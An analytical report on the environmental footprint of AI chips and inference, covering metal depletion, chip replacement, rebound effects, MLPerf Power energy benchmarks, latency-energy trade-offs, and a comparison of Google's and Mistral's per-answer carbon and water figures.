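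### Metals and toxic waste

These figures cover only carbon. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) examined sixteen kinds of environmental damage from one Nvidia A100, the chip that most AI training clusters used between 2020 and late 2023. They took the card apart, weighed the pieces, and dissolved the packaging of its larger chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside. They then ground up samples of most components to identify the metals in them. The companion study, *From FLOPs to Footprints* by Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), lists 32 elements in the hardware and finds that it is about 90% heavy metals.

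They assign each training run a share of the card's environmental damage based on how many hours it uses the card. A card that runs nonstop for three years provides 26,280 hours. By unofficial estimates, GPT-4's training took about 57 million GPU-hours, equivalent to the full three-year lives of nearly 2,200 cards.

For GPT-4, electricity during training caused 96% of the climate damage, but manufacturing dominated six of the sixteen environmental categories. It caused 94% of the human toxicity and 81% of the freshwater eutrophication, the over-fertilising of rivers and lakes. The processor and its memory account for about 82% of the carbon from manufacturing the card, because making advanced chips takes so much energy. The heatsink, a block that is 98% copper, contributes the least carbon but accounts for 80% of the metal depletion and 91% of the cancer-related toxicity.

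Some of the 96% comes from the study's assumptions. Falk and colleagues assume that the card always draws its maximum of 400 watts, and they leave out the host server and the building. They also use Iowa's grid mix, which is closer to Google's location-based accounting than to its market-based accounting.

The usual indicator of metal depletion combines different metals by multiplying the mass of each by a factor for its scarcity relative to antimony, a semi-metal, and adding the results. The total is in kilograms of antimony equivalent. A gram of a scarce metal therefore counts for far more than a gram of a common one, and copper contributes most to the A100's total only because the card contains so much of it.

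Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, applied this indicator and a carbon count to 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. Nobody can take 174 cards apart, so they used a formula:

card = chip area × impact per cm² + memory size × impact per gigabyte + a fixed amount for everything else

Carbon per card rose from around 50 kilograms to around 200. For the H100, the A100's successor, the formula gives 16 kilograms for the chip, 176 for the memory and 33 for the rest, for a total of 225. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board with eight H100s and works out at 164 kilograms each. The totals are fairly close, but Nvidia attributes 42 kilograms to the chip and 68 to the memory. Morand and colleagues probably underestimate the chip because they use manufacturing data from an older Intel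 process, and probably overestimate the memory because they use a fixed memory density. The rising trend is easier to trust than any single card's figure, since Google and Nvidia report similar amounts for recent chips.

Their metal result is weaker. They find depletion per card nearly constant at about 0.006 kilograms of antimony equivalent, but almost all of it comes from the fixed amount, which they took from the A100 and applied to every card, so the formula could hardly have shown a trend. Figures from ADEME, the French environment agency, range from 0.0025 for a small card to 0.0061 for the A100.

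These small amounts add up because so many cards are sold. Nvidia sold around 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. Morand and colleagues estimate that producing one year's cards, from late 2023 to autumn 2024, emitted about 700,000 tonnes of CO2e and used up 18.7 tonnes of antimony equivalent. Running data centres on clean electricity does not reduce these manufacturing impacts.

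### When to replace a chip

CCI can be used to judge whether replacing a chip would reduce emissions. The old chip's embodied emissions have already happened, so the comparison is between its operational emissions and the new chip's total emissions. On Google's market-based figures, keeping a TPU v4 emits 263 grams per 10^18 operations and replacing it with a v5p emits 283, so keeping the v4 is better for emissions. On location-based figures the result reverses, with 713 grams for keeping it and about 668 for replacing it. Replacing a v5p with an Ironwood looks worthwhile on either method, because the v5p's operational emissions of 225 grams are three times Ironwood's total of about 74. These comparisons assume that the new chip lasts six years, that demand stays the same, and that space and money don't matter.

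Owners of small systems face this choice too. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, studied a single server of the kind a university laboratory might own. They attached a wattmeter, measured how efficiently different graphics cards trained the same image model, and calculated how various choices would have affected emissions between 2021 and 2026. The server starts with an Nvidia card from 2019, which the owner either keeps, replaces in 2021, or replaces in 2021 with a card that is itself replaced in 2024. The table breaks down their results for Germany in kilograms of CO2e, assuming the server trains on the same number of images every day.

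| Replacement | Emissions from making the new card | Saved in operation, card busy 30% of the time at first | Saved in operation, card busy 90% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in 2021 | 253 | 251 | 752 |
| Second, in 2024 | 227 | 39 | 118 |

For a lightly used server, the first replacement only breaks even on emissions, while for a busy one it saves about half a tonne. The second replacement raises total emissions in both cases, because the 2024 card is only a little more efficient and has only three years left to offset the emissions from its manufacture. In Poland, where the grid emits more carbon, replacement can save 1.2 tonnes. In Sweden, the grid is so clean that embodied emissions make up most of the total.

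Metal depletion always increases, by 10% with one new card, 19% with two, and 266% if the owner buys a whole new server each time. Water use follows a similar pattern. Newer cards reduce water use where the server runs, but making the hardware uses at least a thousand times more, after weighting for local scarcity. López-Rauhut and colleagues intend their manufacturing figures as orders of magnitude, which is precise enough to show a difference that large.

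They also found cheaper ways to cut emissions. Without updates to PyTorch, the software that runs the training, emissions would have been 23% to 35% higher on the old card. Leaving the lightly used server on around the clock would have added 64%. Either increase is larger than the saving from a new card.

### Better chips and a larger footprint

The calculations so far hold the amount of work fixed, so they leave out any rebound effect. Wright and colleagues describe how a researcher who makes a model train faster can use the spare time to try more settings and more data, and end up consuming more energy than before. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculate that if the owner keeps each new card busy for 90% of the day instead of doing the old amount of work faster, emissions rise by 4.7 tonnes in Germany and 8.9 tonnes in Poland, many times what the new card saved.

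Google's electricity demand grew 37% in 2025. Its greenhouse gas emissions rose 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported, largely because of the manufacture of chips and servers, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The figures below, in millions of tonnes of CO2e, come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the emissions of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The review was less thorough than a full audit.

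| Alphabet's emissions in 2025 | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Own fuel and purchased energy | 2.9 | 15.2 |
| Supply chain and other indirect sources | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Total | 18.8 | 31.2 |

On the market-based figures, 85% of the footprint comes from outside Google's own operations. The largest item, at 9.0 million tonnes, is capital goods such as servers and buildings, which the company counts in full in the year it buys them. Clean-energy contracts remove 93% of Alphabet's location-based energy emissions in North America but only 16% in Asia-Pacific.

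Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, estimates in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) that better hardware, better software and clean-energy purchases avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that the company's footprint would have been five times larger without them. She writes that operational emissions fell 2% during the largest growth in demand in the company's history. Supply-chain emissions grew by 25%, which she attributes to the scale of construction and to Asian grids that have too little clean power.

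Those two numbers imply an actual footprint of about 14.5 million tonnes, below the 18.8 million in the accountants' report. Google tracks its climate goals with a narrower total, which leaves out some purchases it considers peripheral, as ESG Dive reports, and subtracts certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity use.

The 58 million tonnes is an estimate of avoided emissions, which Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) defines as the gap between actual emissions and those in a scenario in which the company took no action. That gap is a fair estimate of the benefit only if Google would otherwise have done the same amount of computing on older, less efficient machines. It almost certainly wouldn't have, because the electricity alone would have cost too much and the grid could not have supplied it. Because the comparison holds the growth in computing fixed, it can't answer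 the objection about rebound, which is that efficiency made some of that growth possible.

Neither Google's totals nor the IEA's global figures prove a rebound, because nobody has measured how much of the growth came from cheaper computing. But Google's footprint has risen while its CCI has fallen.

Brandt adds that nine Google products, including fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped people cut emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025. Those savings may well be real, but the products' users deserve as much credit for them as Google does, and the savings don't show whether Google's chips are efficient.

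### Calculations and answers

CCI rates the machine and ignores what the machine is doing. If the three invented models A, B and C all ran on TPU v4s, they would all have the same CCI, 342, and the measure would pick no winner. A footprint per task needs the number of operations per task, which at 1.95 kWh per 10^18 operations follows from the energy figures. (This assumes that each model keeps the chips as busy as Google's average job.)

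| Model | Operations per task | CO2e per task | CO2e per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 × 10^15 | 1.76 g | 1.95 g |
| B | 1.0 × 10^15 | 0.35 g | 0.44 g |
| C | 0.26 × 10^15 | 0.09 g | 0.15 g |

C has the lowest carbon footprint, as it did in the previous section. Moving A to TPU v5p would cut its footprint by 17%, while switching from A to B would cut it by 80%. A would come close to B's footprint on the older chip only if A ran on an Ironwood, where it would emit about 0.38 grams per task.

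Software can affect emissions per answer and emissions per operation (CCI) differently. Huang and Patterson credit part of Google's gains to mixture-of-experts models, which process each piece of text with only some of their parameters. Such a model needs fewer operations for the same answer, so it lowers emissions per answer. It doesn't in itself lower emissions per operation, and could even raise them if the chips spend more time waiting. Huang and Patterson also credit the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. This improves CCI if 8-bit and 16-bit operations are counted equally, although an 8-bit operation does less work. Finding the footprint of an answer requires measuring emissions per answer, as Google has done for text prompts to its Gemini assistant.

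## MLPerf Power and tests of speed and energy on the same run

An operator can cut a model's energy use by accepting worse answers or by making users wait. MLPerf, the benchmark suite that supplied some of the TPU speeds above, limits both. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, runs the suite. In each test, all entrants run the same model on the same questions. Their systems must keep nearly all of the original model's accuracy, and in tests that imitate a live service they must also answer within a time limit. A system that fails either requirement has no valid result.

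MLCommons compares the systems that pass by their throughput. Entrants may also meter their electricity during the run, which allows a second comparison:

energy efficiency = samples per second ÷ watts = samples per joule

A sample is one unit of work, such as a picture to classify. A system that classifies 1,000 pictures a second while drawing 500 watts handles two samples per joule. In *MLPerf Power*, Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) describe the metering rules and analyse 1,841 results from 60 systems. They presented the work at HPCA 2025, a computer architecture conference. The team includes employees of Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, whose chips MLPerf tests.

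### What the meter covers

For most inference tests, engineers connect the system to a power analyser approved by SPEC, another benchmarking body. A separate computer starts the run and logs the readings. An initial run finds the highest current and voltage, which the engineers use to set the analyser's range for the scored runs. The log must cover at least 60 seconds, so shorter jobs repeat until they fill that time.

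The analyser measures the power used by the whole server, including its processors, memory and fans as well as the AI chips. It leaves out separate storage machines, the time spent loading and preparing data, and any cooling outside the server. Leaving out external cooling favours liquid-cooled systems, because the measurement includes an air-cooled server's fans, while a liquid-cooled server's pumps and chillers may sit elsewhere in the building. Tschand and colleagues deliberately exclude PUE because it describes the building rather than the AI system, and because reviewers could not check every entrant's claim. Anyone who wants to work out a footprint from an MLPerf result has to add the building's overhead.

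Large training clusters have too many machines to measure with power analysers, so entrants use the servers' built-in sensors and may estimate how much power the network switches use. Only 12 of the 1,841 results come from training.

A committee of specialists then checks that each entry's documents are complete and that its power figures are plausible for the hardware. MLCommons publishes the accepted results with their logs. The industry is auditing itself, but competitors have a good reason to look for each other's mistakes. The review can't cover results that companies choose not to submit. In the September 2025 round, only two entries included power measurements, one from Lenovo and one from GATEOverflow, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

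### The energy cost of the last percent of accuracy

MLPerf offers some tests with a choice of two minimum accuracy levels, 99% and 99.9% of what the original model achieves with 32-bit numbers. Entrants save time and energy by quantisation (storing and calculating with shorter numbers), and the minimum limits how much they can shorten them. If the original model gets 90% of questions right, the two minimums are 89.1% and 89.9%, a difference of about eight questions in a thousand.

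For BERT, an older language model, Tschand and colleagues found that data-centre systems were on average half as efficient at the higher accuracy level, so those eight questions doubled the energy used. Entrants could reach the lower level with 8-bit whole numbers but needed 16-bit numbers for the higher one. Newer chips support an 8-bit floating-point format that is accurate enough for both. On these chips, systems are about 85% as efficient at the higher level as at the lower, so they use about 18% more energy.

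Tschand and colleagues also report the following results:

- Classifying a picture with ResNet took 8.7 millijoules on a data-centre system. One answer from Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took 111.4 joules, nearly 13,000 times as much.
- When a fine-tuning job on Llama 2 ran on 64 times as many chips, it finished in 7% of the time but used 3.8 times as much energy. Perfect scaling would have cut the time to 1.6% and left the energy unchanged. The chips spent more of their time exchanging data, and the extra network switches also drew power.
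- Among systems with identical hardware in consecutive rounds, 89% became more efficient through software and settings, and 18% improved by more than half.

Efficiency on the two newest language-model tests also rose more than a hundredfold in about a year. Chips don't improve that fast, so much of the gain probably reflects weak first entries.

The BERT and software comparisons come from MLPerf's "offline" tests, in which the system receives all the work at once and has no time limit. They show how much more energy a system uses to be more accurate, but not how much more it uses to be faster. In "server" tests, requests arrive at irregular intervals and the time limit applies.

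### The 2026 results

MLCommons published version 6.0 of its inference results in April 2026 and version 6.1 in September. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes the April results as only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different system configurations, models and scenarios. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in September a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips was the fastest on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, in both the offline and server tests. Nvidia's largest cluster had 288 chips, so AMD's win is weak evidence about which chip is faster, and it gives no information about energy use.

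Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, first appeared in the same round. HardverFokusz.hu reports that it was 95% ahead of the previous generation, while Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the throughput, presumably on the test that suits it best. Software changes alone sped up Nvidia's systems by up to 1.6 times in under six months.

In November, MLCommons released the first results of MLPerf Endpoints, which measures a system under many different loads. Some of its work imitates AI agents, which, as NVIDIA (2026) explains, carry a growing conversation history from one step to the next. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that throughput per watt on such work rose more than tenfold in one generation. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for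 Vera Rubin systems:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per second | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 161 | 32 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests do better) | 0.2 s | 9.2 s |

The busy system produces 61 times as many tokens, but each user's text appears at a fifth of the speed, after a wait so long that many people would think the system had failed. A vendor could truthfully advertise 161 tokens per second for each user or 48,929 in total, but the system can't reach both figures at the same load.

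### Why quick replies use more energy

Larger batches save energy because requests share work. To produce the next token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and one read serves every request in the batch. The chip also draws power while it waits for memory, and a larger batch spreads that energy over more tokens. But a larger batch also needs more calculation at each step, so every user waits longer for the next token.

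ML.ENERGY, a research group at the University of Michigan, measures both effects. For *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the group tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Larger batches cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its level with smaller batches. The table shows one model, Qwen 3 32B, on a single B200. The energy per answer is the energy per token multiplied by the average number of tokens per answer.

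| Task | Batch | Energy per token | Tokens per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 128 | 0.209 J | 627 | 131 J |
| Conversation | 512 | 0.151 J | 627 | 95 J |
| Problem solving with reasoning | 128 | 0.312 J | 7,035 | 2,192 J |

Quadrupling the batch size cuts the energy used for conversation by more than a quarter. The reasoning task can't use the larger batch because the chip has to keep a record of each long answer in progress, which fills its memory. Reasoning answers are 11 times as long as conversational ones and each token takes twice as much energy, so one answer uses 23 times as much.

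An operator can manage the trade-off between speed and energy by setting a time limit and choosing the configuration that uses the least energy within it. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per token. That is about 7.5 words a second, faster than most people read, so few readers would notice a slowdown within the limit. The lowest-energy configuration that meets it takes 77 milliseconds per token and uses 44% less energy per answer than the fastest one.

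The right latency limit depends on the task. A 300-token answer at 77 milliseconds per token takes about 23 seconds to finish. That is fine for someone reading along, but may be too slow for a programmer who needs all the code before running it. For code, Chung and colleagues would therefore limit the time taken to produce the complete answer.

A tight time limit can also change which chip uses less energy. The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of the 72 language-model comparisons that Chung, Wu and their co-authors made under equal time limits. But at 50 milliseconds per token, one Qwen model used less energy on two H100s than on one B200, because the two H100s could meet the limit with a batch size of 128 and the B200 only with 64.

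ML.ENERGY reads the power sensors inside the chips, so anyone who rents a machine can repeat its tests, whereas MLPerf Power requires someone to attach a power analyser. But chip sensors don't measure the rest of the server, and AI chips account for only about 50% to 70% of a data centre's power. Sensor readings are still far more accurate than the common shortcut of multiplying running time by the chip's rated maximum power, which overstated the energy use of one small coding model by a factor of 4.1. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a new version of its public leaderboard in February, with reasoning tasks and results for the B200 chip.

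### A broader framework with narrow tests

In October 2025, Liu, Liu and Hu proposed a more ambitious plan in *Metrics and evaluations for computational and sustainable AI efficiency*. They would report latency and throughput as distributions, which include the slow replies that an average hides, along with energy use and emissions on the local grid. They would compare only systems that meet the same accuracy constraint. The plan covers data-centre chips, gaming cards and ordinary processors, three software stacks (PyTorch, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT) and three number formats.

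The published results cover much less, since all come from one gaming card, the RTX 3090, running two image classifiers and two small language models from 2022 or earlier. The tables give single latency figures without distributions and don't report accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the faster versions would pass the gate. The image tests use fixed batches of 100 pictures and leave out loading and preparation. In a real service, requests arrive at random and queue, and Liu and colleagues themselves criticise other benchmarks for ignoring this.

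Their main finding is that 8-bit numbers save the most energy. TensorRT with 8-bit numbers used 62% less energy than PyTorch with 16-bit numbers on ResNet-50, the larger image model, but 34% more on the smaller ResNet-18. Chung, Wu and their co-authors also found mixed results with language models, which used more energy with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, but less in 11 of 12 at batch sizes of 65 to 256.

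The most dramatic result, a 96% cut in energy for the language model OPT-1.3B, is doubtful. Latency fell 27-fold but throughput rose only 2.4-fold, although Liu and colleagues define throughput as batch size divided by latency, so the two runs probably didn't do the same amount of work. It is also unclear how much work the energy figures cover. Dividing the energy for ResNet-50 by the time for one batch gives about 43,000 watts on a card with a 350-watt limit, so the energy figure must cover more than a hundred batches. The carbon figures all use the same grid intensity, about 58 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the systems rank in the same order on carbon as on energy.

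### Cost against speed

*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) also measures cost. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry and runs the benchmark every night on hundreds of chips so that the results keep up with software changes. The hardware comes from companies with a stake in the results. AMD provided its MI355X chips, Nvidia gave access to its GB200 and B200 systems, and cloud companies including Oracle, CoreWeave and Crusoe contributed computing time. The two chipmakers also suggest settings for their own products. After AMD noticed that Nvidia's runs included a warm-up phase, SemiAnalysis banned warm-ups and lengthened the test.

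InferenceMAX plots every result against interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. One chart shows the cost per million tokens, which is a chip's hourly total cost of ownership divided by the millions of tokens it produces in an hour. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity from 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts a chip's output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. At a hypothetical $3 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost 14 cents at the lower interactivity and $4.17 at the higher.

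Which chip is cheapest can depend on the speed a buyer chooses. For summarising documents with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, AMD's MI355X cost less per token than Nvidia's B200 up to about 225 tokens per second for each user, and more at higher speeds.

Another chart shows tokens per second per megawatt of the data centre's power supply. At 90 tokens per second per user, Chen and colleagues estimate 2.8 million for the B200 and 900,000 for the older H100. They add up the rated power of the equipment and the building's overhead instead of measuring consumption. This suits an operator who must reserve power in advance, but it doesn't measure energy per token, because equipment running language models usually draws much less than its rated maximum. The method may also put AMD's MI355X, rated at 1.4 kilowatts against 1 kilowatt for the B200, at a disadvantage if it runs further below its rating than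 the B200 does.

Cost per token is a poor measure of energy efficiency here. Chen and colleagues estimate that electricity and data-centre space make up less than 20% of the total cost of ownership, so a chip that produces 20% fewer tokens per megawatt raises the total cost by less than 4%.

SemiAnalysis has updated the benchmark twice. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) renamed it in February 2026, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test based on long coding sessions in August. The 2025 version sent random text, so servers could never reuse earlier work. In the coding sessions, servers can reuse earlier work for more than 95% of the input, so the older costs are a poor guide to the cost of running agents.

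### Gates and the three invented models

Under an accuracy gate, a system cannot make up for falling below the minimum with better speed or energy use, and it gets no credit for exceeding the minimum. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production*, *Position* (2026), applies the same principle to text output. It argues that token counts are comparable only at fixed targets for quality and service, so a saving does not count if it makes answers worse or slower.

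For the three invented models, the accuracy gate decides the winner on energy:

| Accuracy gate | Models that pass | Lowest energy per task |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | A, B and C | C, 0.5 Wh |
| 75% | A and B | B, 2 Wh |
| 85% | A | A, 10 Wh |

With a minimum accuracy of 75%, B wins. C gave the most correct answers per kilowatt-hour under Google's measures, but it is wrong too often to qualify. A is ten points more accurate than B but gets no credit for the difference.

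MLPerf's accuracy requirement would not have excluded C, because a system only has to keep 99% of the original model's accuracy, and C could pass with 59.4%. This relative threshold works for comparing chips that run the same model, but comparing different models requires an absolute minimum accuracy.

A time limit could narrow B's energy advantage. Suppose the operator measured B's 2 Wh per task with large batches, but the limit allows only small ones. If small batches use three to five times as much energy per task, B would need 6 to 10 Wh, compared with A's 10 Wh. The comparison would be fair only if A had to meet the same limit.

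## What Google and Mistral counted in the footprint of one answer

MLPerf measures energy in a controlled test, but in the summer of 2025 two companies published footprints for single answers from their public chatbots. In July, the French developer Mistral AI reported in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) that a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, consumes 45 millilitres of water and depletes metals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. In August, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, emits 0.03 grams of CO2e and consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

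Mistral's answer therefore appears to emit about 35 times as much carbon and to use 173 times as much water. But the two companies drew different boundaries:

| Does the figure include… | Google, median text prompt | Mistral, 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | Yes, 0.02 Wh | Not stated |
| Cooling and power supply | Yes, 0.02 Wh | Yes |
| Making the chips and servers | Yes, for carbon only | Yes |
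| Training | No | No, but Mistral published separate totals |
| Water used by power stations | No | Probably |
| Electricity emissions | Market-based | Location-based |
| Metal depletion | No | Yes |
| Users' own devices | No | No |

### How Google arrived at 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues measured the power drawn by the machines that serve Gemini in normal use. They included every model behind the assistant, even those that classify and route prompts, recorded the power over a day or longer, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. Per prompt, the AI chips use 0.14 Wh, and the processors and memory of their host servers use 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in traffic, add 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power distribution add another 0.02 Wh.

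The carbon and water figures are calculated from the energy used. At 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's market-based carbon intensity for 2024, using 0.24 Wh emits 0.023 grams. Hardware manufacture and Google's direct emissions add 0.010 grams. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, or about a quarter of a millilitre per prompt. As Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, the energy is metered but the carbon and water figures come from company-wide averages, so they don't show the impact of a prompt handled in a particular dry region.

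Many benchmarks count only the AI chips and keep them busier than a public service would. To imitate this, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh. (Their text and table disagree on the carbon and water figures for this narrower method.) Google could have made 0.10 Wh its main figure, so its choice of a broader boundary, which gives 2.4 times as much energy, counts in its favour.

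Elsworth and colleagues report a median. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and publish the average of the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose one company ran all three invented models and sent 55% of its prompts to C, 35% to B and 10% to A. The middle prompt would go to C, so the company would publish 0.5 Wh, but the average prompt would use about 2 Wh, and A would account for half the electricity. Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because a few very heavy prompts distort an average. The median fairly describes a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total energy used.

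The same method produced the paper's best-known claim, that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. Sending the median prompt to a smaller model would count as an improvement under this method, and Elsworth and colleagues list small models distilled from larger ones among the causes. Some of the fall may therefore come from a change in which model answers. Vahdat and Dean (2025), two senior Google engineers, write in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* that the answers also got better, but give no measurements of quality.

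### What Mistral counted

The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out Mistral's life-cycle assessment with support from the French agency ADEME. Carbone 4 reports in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that two other firms, Resilio and Hubblo, independently audited the assessment. Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that Google's figures had no outside check.

Mistral also published totals for its Large 2 model: 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent. Running the servers and their support equipment causes 85.5% of the carbon emissions and 91% of the water use, while making, transporting and scrapping the servers causes 61% of the metal depletion.

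It is unclear whether Mistral's totals cover only training. Mistral labels them the footprint of training but dates them "after 18 months of usage", and its breakdown puts training and inference in one category. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he found this frustrating because people constantly ask how the two compare. If the totals are all training, the model would have to give 18 billion answers to emit as much as its training did. If they include answers, the number is lower by an unknown amount. Mistral recommends that companies publish the footprint of training and of an answer, but it treats the ratio between inference and the whole life cycle as optional.

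In the press report *Mistral's new "environmental audit" shows how much AI is hurting the planet*, Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, objected that Mistral had left out details of its method and its total energy use. Mistral describes its study as a first approximation and admits that it had to estimate the impact of making GPUs.

The metal figure is the hardest to accept because Mistral's footnote equates a kilogram of copper with 0.16 milligrams of antimony, which would mean that one answer depletes as much metal as mining a kilogram of copper. Either the footnote is wrong or Mistral's factors give copper almost no weight, even though copper dominated the metal depletion that Falk and colleagues found for Nvidia's A100.

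### Where the gap comes from

Google's critics objected to two of the differences in the first table. Calma, in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, quotes Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the energy use of data centres. Both argue that Google should also have reported location-based emissions and counted the water that power stations use, which is most of the water a data centre is responsible for. Ren accused Google of "hiding the critical information".

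Readers can correct for both. Elsworth and colleagues give Google's location-based carbon intensity, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, but don't apply it. For water, PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* cites an IEA estimate that 60% of data centres' water consumption is indirect. If Google's 0.26 millilitres is the other 40%, the total is about 0.65 millilitres.

| | Google | Mistral | Mistral ÷ Google |
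|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, as published | 0.033 g | 1.14 g | 35 |
| Carbon, both location-based | 0.093 g | 1.14 g | 12 |
| Water, as published | 0.26 ml | 45 ml | 173 |
| Water, both with power stations | about 0.65 ml | 45 ml | 69 |

The largest difference between what Google and Mistral counted is the accounting method for carbon and probably off-site use for water. The critics are right about both omissions, but correcting them leaves most of the gap between the two companies' figures. The other items don't explain the rest, because Google counts idle machines and cooling, and neither company includes training in its per-answer figure.

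Most of the remaining gap is probably energy per answer, which Mistral hasn't published. If making hardware accounts for 11% of an answer's carbon, as it does for the whole life cycle, the electricity for Mistral's answer emits about 1 gram. That would take 2.9 Wh on a grid at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, or twelve times Google's figure, and more on a cleaner grid. Mistral may have served its answers on cleaner electricity than it used for training, since an answer has about three times as much water use and four times as much metal depletion per gram of carbon as the published totals. Cleaner electricity would also help explain why the water gap is so much wider than the carbon gap.

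Even if the twelvefold difference in energy is real, it doesn't show that Gemini is the cleaner model. Google's figure is for whichever model handles the median prompt, and Google hasn't published the length of the answer. Mistral's figure is for a 400-token answer, apparently from a single model with 123 billion parameters. Mistral found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a small Mistral model might well match Google's figure, and Google's largest model might exceed Mistral's. Neither company reports how good the answers were, so nobody can apply an accuracy gate. Differences in method alone can also create a large gap. Elsworth and colleagues note that two groups measured the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and their results differed by a factor of six.

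Accounting can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. B uses four times as much energy per task as C, but if B's provider calculated its emissions at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and C's provider used 345, B would appear to emit 0.19 grams per task and C 0.17.

Ren also objected to Google's comparison of its 0.26 millilitres with the 50 millilitres in his own research. His figure is an average and includes water used at power stations, while Google's is a median. He faulted Google for not publishing the number of words or tokens in the median prompt. A Google spokesperson told Calma that the company was open to peer review, but it declined to answer her other questions on the record. The blogger Andy Masley defended Google in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, complaining that the critics offered no number of their own. His complaint has some force,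 because 0.24 Wh could account for 45 millilitres only if each kilowatt-hour consumed 187 litres of water, over 160 times what Google's cooling uses.

### Updates and other laboratories

Google did not update the per-prompt figures in its 2026 environmental reporting. It still relies on the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025, and still notes that nobody has independently verified it. In November, Mukherjee (2026) repeated the water figure and the objection to it in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

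Google's total electricity demand, however, rose 37% in 2025, from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours, according to Joshi (2026) in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*. The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* reports that water consumption rose 34%. Even ten billion median prompts a day would use less than 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, so typical text prompts explain very little of the growth in electricity use. The rest must come from heavier prompts, images and video, training, and Google's other services.

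Mistral promised to update its reports and to add the results to a public ADEME database. The most recent survey of such figures, Bahi (2026) in *TokWatt*, still uses Mistral's figures from July 2025.

Bahi found only three companies that publish figures per query. The third is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 millilitres of water. He didn't say what the figures include or how they were calculated, so they are even less comparable than those of the other two companies. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* gives a life-cycle assessment of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, but it covers creating the model rather than answering a question.

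### A database of boundaries

TokWatt, which Bahi released in the autumn of 2026, collects 134 published estimates of energy per AI task from 13 sources. Bahi records whether each estimate includes the AI chips, the host server, idle capacity, the building's overhead and the manufacture of the hardware. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, only one fully includes idle capacity and none includes manufacture. Five, including OpenAI's, come with no description of what they cover.

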